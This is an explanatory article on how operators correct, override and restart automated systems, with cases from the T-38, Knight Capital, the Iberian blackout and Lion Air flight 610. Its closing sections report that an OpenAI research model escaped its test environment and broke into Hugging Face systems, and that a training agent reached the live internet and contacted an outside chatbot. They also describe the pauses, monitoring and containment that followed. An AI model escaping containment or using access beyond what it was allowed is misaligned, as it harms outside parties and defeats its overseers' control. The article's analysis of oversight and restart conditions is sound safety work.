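With the delay, the display shows nothing wrong at first. The operator's first correction then brings the tank from 10 degrees above target to 2. But the display still reads 10 for the next two minutes, so the operator takes off 8 degrees twice more, leaving the tank 14 degrees too cold. By the time the display shows the cold, the tank is almost 16 degrees below target. The operator then overshoots to about 22 degrees too hot, and then to 32 degrees too cold. Each correction is sensible given what the display shows, but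 the operator keeps correcting an error that earlier corrections have already dealt with.

Mathematically, each new error is the current error minus g times the error d steps earlier. Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied equations of this kind. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the exact condition for the error to die away:

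0 < g < 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

The upper limit on the gain is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two steps, 0.45 with three and 0.15 with ten. The water heater's operator used a gain of 0.8 with a delay of two steps, which is above the limit. Full correction, a gain of 1, doubles the variance of a stable process when made without delay, but with a delay of one step it causes swings that never die away.

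The operator could fix this by making smaller corrections, or by making the same large correction and waiting to see its effect. Both work in the example, as the errors in degrees show.

| Minute | 80% correction every minute | 20% correction every minute | 80% correction every third minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | −15.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 21.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
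| 15 | −32.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Waiting works because each correction then responds to a reading that already reflects the previous correction, so the delay no longer affects stability. Waiting also removes the error faster than the small steps do. But the operator does nothing about a disturbance that arrives during the wait.

Delay also makes a well-chosen correction less useful, especially when conditions change quickly. At the polymer plant, laboratory results sometimes arrived too late for the next batch, so Vander Wiel and colleagues adapted their rule to use results that were one batch older. In the 1988 data, using the older results throughout would have raised the typical error from 2.96 to 3.66. In 1989, when the process was more variable, the same delay would have raised it from 3.37 to 6.59.

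### Pilots who overcontrol

Pilots trying to steady an aircraft sometimes set off growing swings, a problem engineers call pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes a severe case from 1960 in an early version of the T-38, a jet trainer. The aircraft's automatic stabiliser had started a small, rapid pitching motion while the pilot was not applying force to the stick. The pilot switched the stabiliser off and took over. Within about one cycle, the aircraft was swinging up and down at five times the force of gravity, and this rose to eight times, close to what the airframe could stand. The aircraft recovered when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

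The pilot had good reason to override the stabiliser, which was misbehaving, but the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses then amplified each other. According to the National Research Council, sustained oscillations require a high gain from the pilot, which happens in precise tasks that need continuous correction. They also usually need a trigger that leaves the pilot's technique mismatched to the aircraft. An autopilot that disconnects while the aircraft is out of balance can be such a trigger. A manual takeover can be one too, so it carries a risk separate from the problem that made it necessary.

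Electronic flight controls can add a delay of tenths of a second between the pilot's command and the movement of the control surfaces. That sounds trivial, but the T-38 went through 1.2 cycles a second, and at that speed a delay of 0.2 seconds is about a quarter of a cycle. A control surface can also reach its maximum speed and fall further behind, and with electronic controls the pilot may not feel this through the stick. (The T-38 had older mechanical controls, and the Council lists the effect of a weight in the control linkage as a factor, so delay alone probably doesn't explain that case.)

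The Council prefers the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" because "pilot-induced" suggests blame, and it attributes most severe cases to flaws in the aircraft's design. Investigators can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but the pilot usually can't in the few seconds available. Letting go worked in the T-38 because the aircraft, unlike a balancing robot, was stable without anyone's inputs.

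Designers can reduce the risk by changing how the controls respond. According to NASA's *F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire*, flights with a modified F-8 jet helped engineers develop a filter that made pilots less likely to overcontrol the Space Shuttle on landing.

### Small and large adjustments to forecasts

Companies that forecast sales provide a much larger record of people correcting machines. Software predicts demand for each product, and planners may change the forecast before the company decides how much to make or order. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three of them, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than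 downward ones.

This is consistent with the case for small corrections, because an adjustment can be large without having a high gain. A planner who expects a promotion to double sales is responding to a fact that the software lacks, not to its last error. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that planners mostly make large changes for good reasons, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many small changes were tweaks that planners made after studying the latest sales movements closely and finding explanations for random swings. At the food manufacturer, they adjusted 91% of the forecasts.

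*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, supports this explanation. At the three manufacturers, larger upward adjustments were in the right direction 74% of the time, but smaller ones only 55%. For downward adjustments the figures were 79% and 63%.

Planners who moved a forecast in the right direction but stopped short of actual sales reduced the error by 30 percentage points on average. Those who went too far reduced it by only 1 point, and those who moved it the wrong way increased it by 29. These differences are partly arithmetic, since a change that stops short always helps, and one that goes too far does harm only if it is more than twice as large as it should have been. A prompt correction becomes unstable beyond the same limit. Arithmetic doesn't determine how often planners made each mistake. Of their upward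 adjustments, 34% were in the wrong direction and another 32% went too far.

Those upward adjustments raised the average error from 29% to 40% but lowered the median error from 20% to 18%. The typical upward adjustment seems to have helped slightly, while a minority of very bad ones caused most of the increase in average error. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from their colleagues in sales. They calculate that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

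Upward adjustments at the fourth company, a retailer, doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, a far worse result than at the other three. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not how much they would probably sell, so accuracy was the wrong test. Accuracy and profit can also diverge when everyone agrees on what they are forecasting. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found this at the spare parts chain where merchants' adjustments raised profits.

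Later evidence is somewhat less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments again did worse, and large downward ones did best. The researchers found little sign that planners made good use of information the software lacked. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) name a large error in the previous forecast as one reason planners intervene. If that error was due to chance, reacting to it adds variation, just as moving the funnel does.

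### Choosing the step, the wait and the limits

A designer who lets operators correct a system should keep the gain well below the stability limit, partly because operators rarely know how strongly the system responds. The rule of thumb at the polymer plant was that a gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units, half the 1.5 units the researchers settled on. An operator who used this rule to cancel each error in full would have made corrections twice as large as the error, which puts the gain at the stability limit even with no delay.

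Corrections by different people also add up. If two operators each remove 60% of the same error without knowing about each other, their combined gain is 1.2. The system is then stable if their readings are current but unstable if the readings are one step late. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of a conference room where people adjust the thermostat as they come in. Each person reacts to how the room feels at that moment, and together they make the temperature vary more over the day. A display of recent corrections, including those that have not yet taken effect, would help operators avoid correcting the same error twice.

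After a correction, the controls could block another one at least until the effect of the first has had time to appear in the readings. This wait should not apply to the emergency stop, because an operator who discovers a new danger in the meantime must still be able to halt the system.

If volatile conditions double the ordinary variation and the control limits stay where they are, a process with nothing wrong with it will cross them in about 13% of readings instead of 0.27%, and operators will spend their time on interventions that can't help. Recalculating the limits from recent data fixes this, but the recalculation shouldn't be automatic, because the extra variation may itself be the fault. Wide limits are also slow to reveal small changes. With limits at three standard deviations, a lasting shift of one standard deviation goes unnoticed for 44 readings on average. Safety limits, like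 the temperature that would kill the grower's plants, should stay fixed.

Showing operators that their corrections are doing harm may not be enough. Fildes and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed them that this was reducing accuracy and costing them money. Limits and waiting periods are therefore more likely to work if the designer builds them into the controls than if operators only read about them in training.

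## Interventions that act on the wrong cause

Smaller corrections and longer waits help only if each correction pushes the system in the right direction. Sometimes an operator misreads the cause of a symptom and makes the fault worse by acting on it. If nothing else disturbs the system, a correction with gain g should leave 1 − g times the original error, but the same correction in the wrong direction leaves 1 + g times the error. At a gain of 0.2, four corrections in the wrong direction roughly double the error, and smaller corrections only slow its growth.

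An operator can also identify the symptom correctly and still do harm, because most actions change more than one thing. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital spread a software fault by removing code that worked. In 2025 Spain's grid operators damped a dangerous oscillation with measures that also raised the voltage, and the grid collapsed from high voltage minutes later.

### Knight Capital's attempted repair

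Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The main public account of how the router failed on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and handle orders for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed it on the router's eight servers in stages, but a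 technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The flag started the new code on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth, where the counter no longer stopped it.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to an SEC press release (2013). Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

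Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders carrying the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC did not record the team's reasoning, but the team seems to have concluded that the new code was faulty, when the fault was that one server didn't have it. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response when trouble starts on the morning the change goes live. Comparing the servers would have shown which explanation was right, because the seven that had the new code were processing orders correctly. Removing the code from only one server and watching what happened would also have shown this, with less damage.

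That is easy to see afterwards. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an essay by a web operations engineer, warns against using the SEC's order to explain the accident. The SEC's job was to list the rules that Knight broke, so its order leaves out what the staff were trying to achieve, what competed for their attention and what they did well. Share trading also has no independent accident investigator like the one in US aviation. This is a good reason not to judge the team harshly. It matters less for the design of the router, because an automatic limit would have worked whether or not the team diagnosed the fault correctly.

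### What a limit would have changed

The unwanted trades went into a holding account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account also held positions from other sources.

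If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. Knight might have wanted a looser limit to avoid halting the router over harmless mismatches, but even one a hundred times as high would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $14 million instead of $460 million. The positions probably built up less evenly than this, but even if the $14 million estimate is several times too low, the looser limit would still have prevented most of the loss.

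Knight knew how to build such a control. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

US law already required something similar for the router. In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers with direct access to exchanges. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a pre-set credit or capital limit, that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

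The rule also imposes a general duty to manage the risks of market access. The SEC found that this duty required Knight to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that one system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised Knight for acting only to prevent an exact repeat of each incident.

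### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, summarises the report's main findings.

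In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, stayed mostly within Iberia. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it to a malfunction in the controls of a solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia swung against eastern Europe, a pattern grid engineers know well.

The operators had good reason to act. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1996 oscillation in the western United States that grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds and blacked out much of the region. Several American operators have since adopted procedures for switching extra transmission lines into service when oscillations appear.

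The Spanish and French operators also had a common protocol. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), they switched lines on, reduced the flow from Spain to France and set a direct-current link between the countries to carry fixed power. Spain's operators reconnected about ten high-voltage lines. Because the voltage dipped during the swings, they also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage.

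Damping measures how fast a swing dies away. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% at the end of the first oscillation and about 4% at the end of the second. At 6%, each swing is about 31% smaller than the one before.

The same measures raised the voltage because they left the grid with more reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus of it pushes the voltage up. A line produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 units and absorbs 100, removing 40 on balance. If an operator connects an identical line beside it, each carries half the current and absorbs only 25. Together they produce 120 units and absorb 50, adding 70 on balance. Cutting exports also reduces the current, so the lines absorb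 less reactive power.

By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage on the main grid had settled below 420 kilovolts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Then large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Under the Spanish rules of the time, these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the cut changed the reactive power balance by about 100 megavars, and the voltage rose.

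At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, along with 355 megawatts of generation. The plants connected through it had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:24 the Iberian Peninsula had lost its last electrical link to the rest of Europe.

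As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic schemes responded by cutting off customers. The schemes worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not a surge in voltage. Cutting off customers is the right response when a shortage is the only problem. Here it also lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power. According to Bialek, the voltage then rose further and more plants disconnected.

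### How much the damping measures mattered

The panel found no single root cause. In ENTSO-E's briefing, the damping measures appear in the analysis of causes as a reason why the lines were lightly loaded. The briefing describes them as "successful in damping the oscillations" and adds that the voltage stayed "within operational range" afterwards. The other causes include:

- conventional power stations that did too little to control the voltage;
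- renewable plants that didn't respond to voltage at all;
- reactors that staff had to switch by hand;
- a very small gap between the highest voltage Spain allowed and the level at which plants disconnect;
- protection settings that disconnected some plants too early.

ENTSO-E's short summary of the conclusions lists the oscillations as one of many interacting factors but does not mention the measures against them. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts at least 15 factors in the full report. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's main finding, that the "key phenomenon" was ineffective voltage control in Spain. The panel therefore treats the damping measures as having helped create the conditions for the blackout, not as the trigger or main cause.

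Some engineers blame the measures more. Bialek lists overlooked interactions between the oscillations and voltage control as a direct cause, along with Spain's inadequate voltage control arrangements. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, goes further and argues that the operators treated symptoms without resolving the root cause. EPRI also doubts that the measures did much for the oscillations, because damping was close to zero while they lasted. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in where the blame falls, paid for the review.

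EPRI's doubt seems more justified for the first oscillation than for the second. An oscillation driven by a faulty plant continues for as long as the plant keeps driving it, and looks undamped however strong the grid is. The first oscillation may have ended partly because the plant's behaviour changed. The second was a natural oscillation between regions, the kind the protocol was meant for, so the rise in damping after the operators acted is better evidence that they stopped it.

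EPRI also suggests using generators fitted with stabilisers tuned to the swing, which tend to damp it better than extra lines do. Hydroelectric plants can often start quickly enough to help. They can also control voltage, which would have been a useful side effect.

Extra lines don't always improve damping much. In a small test model, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues went from two connecting lines to four. Damping rose from 2.4% to 6.2% when the lines carried a heavy flow, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% when they carried a light one. Lightly loaded lines also tend to leave the voltage high, so operators gain least from reconnecting lines when the voltage has little room to rise.

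It was still right to act on the oscillations, given what happened in 1996, but the protection against high voltage afterwards was weak. Staff reconnected some reactors, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, but about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was still disconnected when the final rise began. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. It points out that rapid switching can outpace the software that control rooms use to check the state of the grid, which typically runs every five or ten minutes. The operators may therefore have been changing the grid faster than they could check the effects.

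The readings they did have could also look normal when the voltage elsewhere was too high. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on the main grid beside it was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Protection equipment often measures the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high while the grid side looks normal. The official scale for classifying incidents would not have helped either. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's final report, the earlier oscillations met none of the scale's criteria, and neither did the high voltage in Spain, which lasted 16 seconds when the scale requires more than 30.

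### Halting or diagnosing first

Knight's team could have disconnected the router and then looked for the fault. Suppose a suspected fault is real with probability p, costs r for every minute the system keeps running, and takes T minutes to diagnose. Diagnosing it live costs prT on average, so the operator should halt first if halting costs less than that. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Even with only a 50% chance that something was badly wrong and a diagnosis that took five minutes, a halt was worth up to $25 million. (This assumes that the fault is as easy to find in a stopped system. Some faults appear only under live traffic, so engineers need good logs.)

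Halting the system first also makes a wrong repair much cheaper, because the mistake then only delays recovery. For example, a fault on one of eight servers might cost $1 million a minute, and the engineers might be 80% sure that removing the latest code will end it at once. If they are wrong, the fault spreads to all eight servers for the five minutes they need to find the real cause, which costs $40 million. Removing the code from the live system therefore costs $8 million on average, while leaving it in place and investigating for five minutes costs $5 million. The live repair is the better choice only if the engineers are more than 87.5% sure.

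Spain's grid operators could not respond by stopping the grid, because that would have caused the blackout they were trying to prevent. Restoring power took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, and several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed. Partial halts are possible, such as cutting off some customers or separating one region from another, but each suits a particular kind of problem. Someone therefore has to diagnose the problem first, either in the control room or when writing the automatic rule. On 28 April, the rule for cutting off customers was designed for a different emergency.

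Operators had no time to diagnose the problem at the end either. Albustami and Taha report that the panel found manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have acted in time, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel's recommendations include switching reactors automatically and having renewable plants respond to voltage.

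Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but a crew can usually head for a runway while they work out what is wrong. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* mentions Swissair Flight 111, whose pilots disagreed about whether to follow the emergency checklist before the aircraft crashed in 1998. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the fire would not have left the crew enough time to land safely even if they had turned for the airport at the first smell of smoke, so the accident is not strong evidence for landing first. The case for landing first is that a crew can turn back if the smell proves harmless, but may run out of time if they wait to find out.

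When a system cannot safely halt, it makes sense to start with a step that is easy to reverse and to check beforehand what else it will change. Albustami and Taha have built a tool that makes this check for power grids. For each possible event, including an operator's own switching, it predicts the voltage at every plant's protection equipment over the next few moments and shows which plants would disconnect. In simulations, including one on a large model that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it identified every event that led to a further disconnection within the period it covered. To get the full benefit, a control room would need to know each plant's protection settings, which grid operators often don't have. Where data are missing, the tool reports that it cannot show a plant to be safe, which at least warns the operator before reconnecting the lines.

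## How an override ends and control returns

Stopping a system before diagnosing it only helps if the system stays stopped until someone finds the fault. Many overrides end sooner, when the operator lets go of a control or a timer runs out. The automation then acts on the same information, and if that information is still wrong, the operator has to override it again. In 2018, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 overrode the automation more than 20 times in about six minutes before they lost control.

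### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, an adjustment pilots call trim. The Indonesian safety investigation's report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that MCAS took its data from a single faulty sensor and that Boeing had not told pilots about the system.

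The sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, this error triggered MCAS, which trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The captain could stop it by pressing a switch on the control wheel that trimmed the nose back up. But this override ended five seconds after the captain released the switch, and MCAS started again because the sensor still read too high.

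KNKT's preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) describes how the pilots briefly stopped the automatic trim, apparently without knowing why it stopped. Soon after the trim began, they extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS. When they retracted the flaps, the trim returned and continued for the rest of the flight.

Waiting between corrections helps when a reading is delayed, because it gives the reading time to catch up. The five-second wait couldn't help here because the sensor's reading was wrong, and neither the pilots' trim inputs nor a longer wait would have corrected it.

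The pilots' corrections could also fall behind. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees from wherever the pilot had left it, with no limit on the total. If a pilot reverses 2 degrees each time, six full activations leave the stabiliser 3 degrees further towards nose-down. The captain mostly kept up, but about a minute before the crash handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The nose-down trim built up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

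The aircraft did have a latching override. Two switches between the pilots cut power to the stabiliser's motor until someone moves them back. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. Their captain used the switches to turn the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned the motor off again for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and landed safely.

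The crew of flight 610 never used the switches. They were also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The checklist that calls for the switches is for trim that runs continuously, but MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed the other way. Each correction seemed to work for a few seconds, which made the fault harder to recognise.

The previous crew's override protected only their own flight. KNKT found that they left an incomplete record of the defects. Nobody fixed the fault, and the next crew took off with the motor back on and no warning that anyone had needed to switch it off. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, so the repeated activations were only part of the cause. But a better rule for when MCAS could start again would have given the crew a much easier problem.

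### How Boeing changed the system

In its response to the final report, Boeing said MCAS would now turn on only if both of the aircraft's sensors agreed. It would activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and it would never trim so far that the pilots could not counter it with the control column.

The version of MCAS that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart. On flight 610, the readings differed by about 21 degrees. After a genuine activation, MCAS cannot act again until the measured angle has fallen back to a low value. Under the old design, a high reading that never changed could trigger MCAS any number of times.

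The comparison alone would probably have saved flight 610. The other two changes matter when both sensors fail in the same way, for instance because of ice. The pilots would then face only one false activation, which they could counter with the control column.

The redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX stops operating when its two sensors disagree, because the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. This is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A balancing robot would fall if it switched off its balance control, so it would need a third source of information if its only two tilt sensors disagreed.

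Designers could also treat an override as evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose 1% of a system's activations are false, and pilots oppose 95% of the false ones but only 10% of the correct ones. After one override, the chance that the system is wrong rises from 1% to about 9%. After a second it is 48%, and after a third it is 90%. These figures assume that each override is an independent judgement, so they overstate the evidence, since a pilot who misreads the situation once will probably misread it again. Pilots sometimes do hold the nose up in a real stall, as happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, and a system that stopped activating after three overrides would leave such a pilot without help when it was most needed. Still, 20 overrides in a row should affect whether a system activates again, and in 2018 they had no effect on MCAS once the five seconds were up.

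### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

Even when the readings are accurate, a system can switch on and off too often. Suppose a drone delivery company grounds its drones when gusts exceed 40 km/h and lets them fly again when gusts drop below 40. If gusts stay close to that limit for several minutes before dying down, the company could ground and release the drones repeatedly.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
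|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts (km/h) | 36 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 38 | 41 | 39 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| Stop above 40, restart below 40 | Fly | Stop | Fly | Stop | Fly | Stop | Fly | Fly | Fly | Fly |
| Stop above 40, restart below 30 | Fly | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Fly |

If the company uses the same threshold for grounding and relaunching the drones, it grounds and relaunches them three times in ten minutes. If it uses a lower threshold for relaunching, it does so only once. The drones then spend eight minutes on the ground instead of three, but the company loses less than five minutes' worth of deliveries, because a drone can't deliver much in a minute between two landings.

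Engineers call this gap hysteresis. Inside the gap, the right action depends on what the system was already doing. At 35 km/h, drones in the air keep flying and drones on the ground stay there.

The gap should be wide compared with the random variation in the readings. In the worst case, the true level is halfway between the two thresholds, and the readings scatter around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the gap has width w, the system switches whenever a reading is more than w/2 from the true level on one particular side. On average, this happens about once in 2 readings with no gap, once in 6 with a gap of 2σ, once in 44 with 4σ, and once in 741 with 6σ. A modest gap therefore removes most of the needless switching, and a very wide one mainly keeps the system off for longer.

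A gap between the stopping and restarting thresholds works less well when stopping the machine changes the reading. Suppose a motor heats by 2 degrees a minute while it runs and cools by 1 degree a minute while it is off, and a safety device stops it at 80 degrees. If the device restarts the motor at 79 degrees, the motor runs for 30 seconds, stays off for a minute and starts 40 times an hour. If the device waits until 60 degrees, the motor runs for 10 minutes, stays off for 20 and starts twice an hour.

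The second setting puts less strain on the motor, but with either setting the motor runs a third of the time and overheats every time it runs. A cool motor is evidence that stopping it worked, but it provides very little evidence about whether the motor can run safely, because that depends on why it overheated.

### When a restart should need a person

If the cause of an override may still be present, the system can either restart automatically or latch, meaning it stays off until someone resets it. Power companies often combine the two. On overhead lines, a switch called a recloser cuts the current when it detects a fault, then restores it after a short wait, because many faults come from lightning or a branch that has since fallen clear. After a few failed attempts, it locks open until a crew resets it.

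Each failed attempt makes a lasting fault more likely. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary, and an attempt restores the power 75% of the time if the fault is temporary but never if it is permanent. The first attempt then succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails, the fault is as likely to be permanent as temporary, so the second attempt has a 37.5% chance and the third only 15%. If a failed attempt does $1,000 of damage and a successful one saves a $5,000 visit by a crew, trying again is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above one in six. The switch should therefore try twice and then latch. (Some coding agents have a similar limit, and return to manual approval after repeated blocks.)

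Latching shifts the risk to whoever ends the override. Herrmann's truck drivers forgot to turn their braking assistant back on, while Lion Air's ground staff and next crew had the opposite problem, a system that was back on too early. A display showing that the latch is on would help with the first mistake. The reset should require a record of why somebody stopped the system and what has changed since, to prevent the second. An operator can also test the system before giving it full control, as the captain did the evening before the crash when he turned the motor back on and watched the result. That test was fairly safe because he was ready to switch the motor off again.

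Returning control to an automatic system can cause a new problem even after the original one is gone. Many automatic controllers add up past errors and push harder the longer an error lasts. For example, a maintenance crew might hold a water heater off for ten minutes while the tank sits 5 degrees below its target. If the controller keeps adding up the error during that time, it accumulates 50 degree-minutes. At 0.1 kilowatts per degree-minute, it then calls for 5 kilowatts more than before and overheats the tank. The usual remedy is for the controller to track the operator's setting during the override, so that it resumes from the heater's actual state.

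### OpenAI's two pauses

AI companies have no instrument that measures whether training is safe to restart. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately and allowed that work to resume once it met the new security requirements.

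OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI paused it because of the break-in and because early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

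During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring to more kinds of work. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wanted to train on a smaller scale first and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training task reached the live internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set two conditions for ending the pause: confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attack tests. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes both conditions.

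These conditions are better than waiting for the alarms to stop. No agent in training can escape while training is halted, so a week without incidents doesn't show that the containment works. Attack tests provide evidence about the containment before training resumes.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with frontier training cut off from the internet. The company had also added blocks at two independent layers, so that one mistake would no longer be enough to let a model out. This is closer to Boeing's redesign than to a reset, because OpenAI changed what the system could do before resuming work.

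The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards, so its requirements for restarting may have been too weak. But monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes, which suggests that at least some of the summer's work was useful. OpenAI's safety argument for the run had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but its other assumption, that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, held.

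### How quickly the company could stop

Stopping the agent took much longer than noticing it. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, and the job stopped two and a half hours later. These times come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which sets out the safeguards the company now uses.

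In August, OpenAI had described a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied here, they overran the time limit by about two hours.

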